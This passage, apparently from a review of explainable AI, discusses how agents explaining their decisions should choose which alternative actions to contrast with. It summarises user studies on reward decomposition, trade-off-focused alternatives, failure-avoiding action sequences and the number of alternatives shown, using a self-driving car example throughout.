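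Lee and colleagues compared three ways of teaching, with 68 people in each group. One group saw demonstrations chosen in advance, another also took tests and saw the correct answers, and a third got extra demonstrations and tests aimed at their mistakes. The average loss, meaning how much reward people's predicted paths lost compared with the best path, was 0.42 for the first group, 0.29 for the second and 0.24 for the third. The third group's loss was significantly lower than the first group's, by 43%, but the second group's did not differ significantly from either.

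This is the strongest result for a model of what users expect from an agent, because people had to predict the agent's behaviour. But the third group also practised the kind of question used in the final test, and the demonstrations chosen in advance already accounted for likely expectations. The study therefore shows that adapting to a person's mistakes can help, but not how much of the benefit came from better predictions of the alternatives.

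A simpler approach is to collect the mistakes that people make most often. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, took common wrong predictions from an earlier study of the same robot tasks and showed them to new learners, who had to explain and correct the errors. If no single wrong path made up a majority, Narayan looked for different paths that came from the same misconception, such as underestimating the penalty for mud.

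This approach predicts an alternative without modelling how people think, but it works only for scenes in which people have already made predictions. Narayan tested 39 participants and found no significant effect on how well they predicted the robot's path. Among the 30 who returned a day or so later, the group that had seen wrong examples had improved slightly on average while the control group had got worse, but this difference was not significant either.

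Narayan's study offers some support for how Lee and colleagues model learners. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly reasoned about the robot's rewards and costs, and only 2 mostly copied what they had seen in earlier demonstrations.

Any model a designer uses will sometimes predict the wrong alternative, so the explanation should name the alternative it uses. If the car says only that it moved right because this was faster, a passenger who was wondering about the left lane may wrongly conclude that moving left would have been slower. If the car says that moving right was faster than braking, the passenger can tell that it predicted the wrong alternative and ask about moving left.

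## Would showing several alternatives remove the need to choose?

Showing every alternative removes the need to choose, but it is practical only when the agent has few actions and the user looks at few moments. Otherwise the designer can merge the answers for all the alternatives or show a small selection of them. A merged answer can be as long as the full explanation it replaces, and to show a selection the designer still has to decide which alternatives to include. In the driving example, three reasonable rules for choosing two alternatives each leave out a different one of the three usual picks.

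### Showing every action

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a small strategy game in which an agent controls a tank. At each decision the agent must attack an object in one of four quadrants, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damaging friends. Reward decomposition split the agent's predicted reward for each action into six kinds, so showing all four actions took 24 bars.

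The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, and divided them into four groups. One group saw only the game and the score. The other three also saw reward bars, saliency maps (which highlight the objects that most affected the agent's estimates), or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

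| Difference in description scores | p |
|---|---|
| Bars and maps, compared with neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars, compared with everyone who didn't | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw maps, compared with everyone who didn't | 0.086 |

The bars seem to have helped, but only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither.

The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. It predicted harm to its friends even when it attacked enemies, because it had learned its values while sometimes acting at random. Only eight people noticed the flaw, and all of them had seen the bars. An explanation that showed only the difference between two actions might have hidden it, since an error that affects both actions partly cancels out.

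Participants did not get better at predicting the agent over the 14 decisions. On three of them, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most. People with both also spent more time on every decision than expected from the separate delays for bars and maps. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper on the same experiment, describes the mental effort that the combination required as disproportionately high.

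The number of actions may not have caused this overload. Everyone who saw bars saw them for all four actions, and the worst problems arose among those who also had maps. The program computed five map images for each bar, or 120 for a single decision. Some COViz participants also found a combined display confusing, although it covered only two actions. An experiment to find out how many alternatives people can handle would have to vary their number and keep the type of explanation the same.

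### How the comparisons add up

If an agent has n actions and C kinds of reward, comparing its preferred action with every alternative at M moments gives

M × (n − 1) × C

differences to read. For the driving agent this is 4 × 4 = 16 at each moment, and 1,280 for an 80-step drive. These figures cover only single actions, and some games have far too many of those to list even for one step: Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10²⁶ for StarCraft II.

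A designer can reduce M by explaining fewer moments. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) describes explaining a robot's action in every state along its route as tedious or even infeasible, and explains only the states where the choice of action matters most. But the designer then has to make a second choice, about which moments to explain, and the earlier discussion of importance scores showed that this choice affects what people learn.

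Showing all the alternatives makes it harder for a company to make a poor decision look sensible by comparing it only with a disastrous one. But the user then has to find the better alternatives in the list. Gajcin and Dusparic point out in their review that people prefer explanations that give a few important causes to ones that list every cause. A passenger who stops reading after the first few of 16 numbers has still seen only a selection, determined by the order of the rows.

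### Combining the answers

A program can merge the reasons for rejecting the alternatives instead of listing the alternatives. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* does this for belief-desire-intention agents, which have explicit goals and plans. When a user asks why the agent did X without naming an alternative, the program takes the union of the explanations for all valid alternatives, so it includes every reason that is relevant to at least one of them.

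A valid alternative is intuitively an action the agent could have taken instead of X. Checking this directly would mean searching through possible courses of action, so the method uses the agent's tree of goals and plans. An alternative is valid if it and X belong to different branches of the same choice, and each could be the first action on its branch.

In the paper's example, an agent that wants coffee can go to the kitchen, to the office of a colleague called Ann, or to a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, which can be the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann is out, a colleague's card is available, and the agent has money. The agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

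Suppose the user asks why it took its own card. The full explanation has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the agent didn't take a colleague's card, only two parts of the explanation remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. But going to the shop and going to Ann's office are also valid alternatives, because each is the first action of another way to get coffee. Under the paper's definitions, the contrast with going to the shop needs all six parts. The union therefore contains all six, and the user who named no alternative gets the full explanation.

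The definition can also exclude an alternative that a user has in mind. Going to the kitchen is the second step of the kitchen plan, so under the definition it has no valid alternative. But someone who first notices the agent on its way there may well wonder why it isn't going to the shop.

In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrasts with a single alternative stayed short even when the full explanations grew long. The paper does not report how long the unions were.

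Its human evaluation did not test the union either. It asked 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, comparing full explanations, contrasts with one alternative, and no explanation. People preferred the contrast in two of the six scenarios, preferred the full explanation in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and the contrast was "I did this because I have a spatula." The implied alternative was tossing the pancake, so the contrast left out that the first side was ready. The paper suggests that participants may not have been thinking of tossing it, which would explain their preference.

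A union could avoid such omissions, but it might bring back the problems of long explanations. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who were given none. The paper's speculative interpretation is that long or complex explanations can reduce confidence.

Merging also hides which reason applies to which alternative. In the driving example, moving right is better on speed than slowing down or idling, but worse than moving left or speeding up. It is better on collisions than idling or speeding up, and equal to slowing down or moving left. A merged explanation would list speed both for and against the decision. It would also cite collisions to a passenger who asked about slowing down, even though the two actions tie on collisions. Labelling each reason with its alternatives would fix this, but would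 turn the merged answer back into a list of comparisons.

### Choosing alternatives for their trade-offs

A shorter list could contain only the alternatives that do better on at least one objective. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) applies this idea to a robot that crosses a building while trying to limit travel time, collisions and intrusions on people's private areas. For each objective, the program looks for another plan that does better on it. The explanation might be that the robot could arrive five minutes sooner, but with 0.4 more expected collisions, and that the time saved is not worth the extra risk.

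Let J_i(π) be the expected total for objective i under plan π, where lower is better, and let π* be the robot's own plan. To find the alternative for objective i, the program solves a new planning problem:

minimise Σ k_j J_j(π) over the other objectives j, subject to J_i(π) ≤ J_i(π*) − δ_i

The weights k_j set the relative importance of each objective after all objectives are put on a common scale. The full method also keeps a small weight on objective i. The alternative is therefore a plan that gains at least δ_i on objective i while giving up as little as possible on the others. If no plan does better on objective i, the explanation is that the robot has already achieved the best possible value.

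The minimum gain δ_i keeps out near-duplicates, though a tiny δ_i could still let through a plan that saves only one second. The program might find no plan if δ_i is large, so Sukkerd and colleagues also let it accept a smaller gain at a penalty. They leave open how to set the minimum and the penalty.

This approach has two advantages over a list of actions. The number of alternatives cannot exceed the number of objectives, and each alternative is a whole plan, so the robot doesn't undo it on the next step.

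In a study with 99 people, each participant received a set of priorities, such as a cost of $1 for every second of travel. They then judged whether the robot's plan was the best available under those priorities. Everyone saw the plan and its expected results, and about half also saw between one and three alternatives with explanations. The alternatives multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. For a typical participant, the researchers' statistical model implies these chances of being right:

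| Robot's priorities | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

The improvement in the second row is especially useful because participants were more likely to notice when the robot's priorities differed from theirs, even though each explanation ended with the robot's judgment that the alternative was not worth it.

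The study doesn't show that this rule chooses better alternatives than another would, because the comparison group saw no alternatives. The task also suited the explanations, because participants could use their priorities to work out the cost of each plan they saw and reject the robot's plan if another had a lower cost.

In the driving example, moving left and speeding up each gain more speed than moving right, while slowing down and idling have no advantage over it. A rule that keeps every action with some advantage therefore keeps the second-best and worst actions and drops the one the passenger asked about. Sukkerd and colleagues' full procedure would keep only moving left, because it looks for one alternative per objective and moving left gains more speed than speeding up, without the risk of a crash.

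The explanation could add that moving right was at least as safe as any other action, but this would not correct the passenger's mistaken belief that braking was dangerous.

### Offering several ways to avoid a failure

After a failure such as a crash, *ACTER* searches for a varied set of changes to the agent's last few actions that would have prevented the failure. Users might disagree about whether the car should have slowed down or changed lanes, so the method is designed to offer both options.

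The search starts with slightly altered copies of the original sequence, then repeatedly combines and changes them. It accepts only sequences that avoid the failure, and favours those whose changes are small, few and recent, and those that would still work if, for example, the other cars behaved differently. These criteria conflict, so the program keeps sequences that no other sequence beats on every criterion. If too many are equally good, it keeps those that differ most from the rest in how they balance the criteria.

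On the simulated highway, the program found at least one solution for 89% of the crashes and an average of 2.36 sequences per crash. Finding varied sequences meant changing more of the agent's actions, 30% on average compared with 20% for simpler methods.

In the 60-participant user study mentioned earlier, people who saw alternative sequences identified the action to change about as often as the others (42.6% versus 42.2% of the time) and found a correction slightly less often (17.0% versus 18.5%). Yet they were significantly more confident that they understood the agent. The study did not compare one alternative with several, so it cannot show whether variety helps.

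### Three alternatives or nine?

The most direct evidence about the number of alternatives comes from a study of a different kind of agent, an AI that analyses data (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Path Maps*). An analyst asking whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, for example, can make many defensible choices, which lead to different answers. Each of 48 people with some knowledge of statistics saw a single analysis of one dataset and several analyses of another. The single analysis always had the highest or lowest result of the whole set.

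To measure how strongly an extreme result influenced people, the researchers asked for their beliefs before and after:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (result shown − initial belief)

Seeing several analyses lowered the weight people gave to the result by 0.28, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely). People also took over two minutes longer and reported more mental effort, but two-thirds preferred seeing several. Some of the benefit may come from which analyses they saw, since the larger displays always included the middle result and the single-analysis display never did.

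In the larger display, half the participants saw three analyses and half saw nine. Showing nine instead of three lowered the weight by a further 0.08, but the uncertainty ranged from a reduction of 0.25 to an increase of 0.10. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that adding alternatives brings diminishing returns and that a small sample is a promising compromise. With 24 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful difference.

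The three analyses were the ones with the lowest, middle and highest results, so even this sample depended on a selection rule. Applied to the five Q-values in the driving example, the same rule would pick speeding up (−4), slowing down (7) and the agent's own choice of moving right (12). Two other rules would give different pairs of alternatives:

| Rule | Left (second-best) | Slower (the passenger's question) | Faster (worst) |
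|---|---|---|---|
| Two highest-ranked alternatives | Shown | Shown | Left out |
| Better than the agent's choice on some kind of reward | Shown | Left out | Shown |
| Lowest, middle and highest Q-values | Left out | Shown | Shown |

With the first rule, the passenger would not learn about the possible crash. With the second, they would not get an answer to the question about braking, and with the third, they would not see the choice between speed and the right-hand lane.
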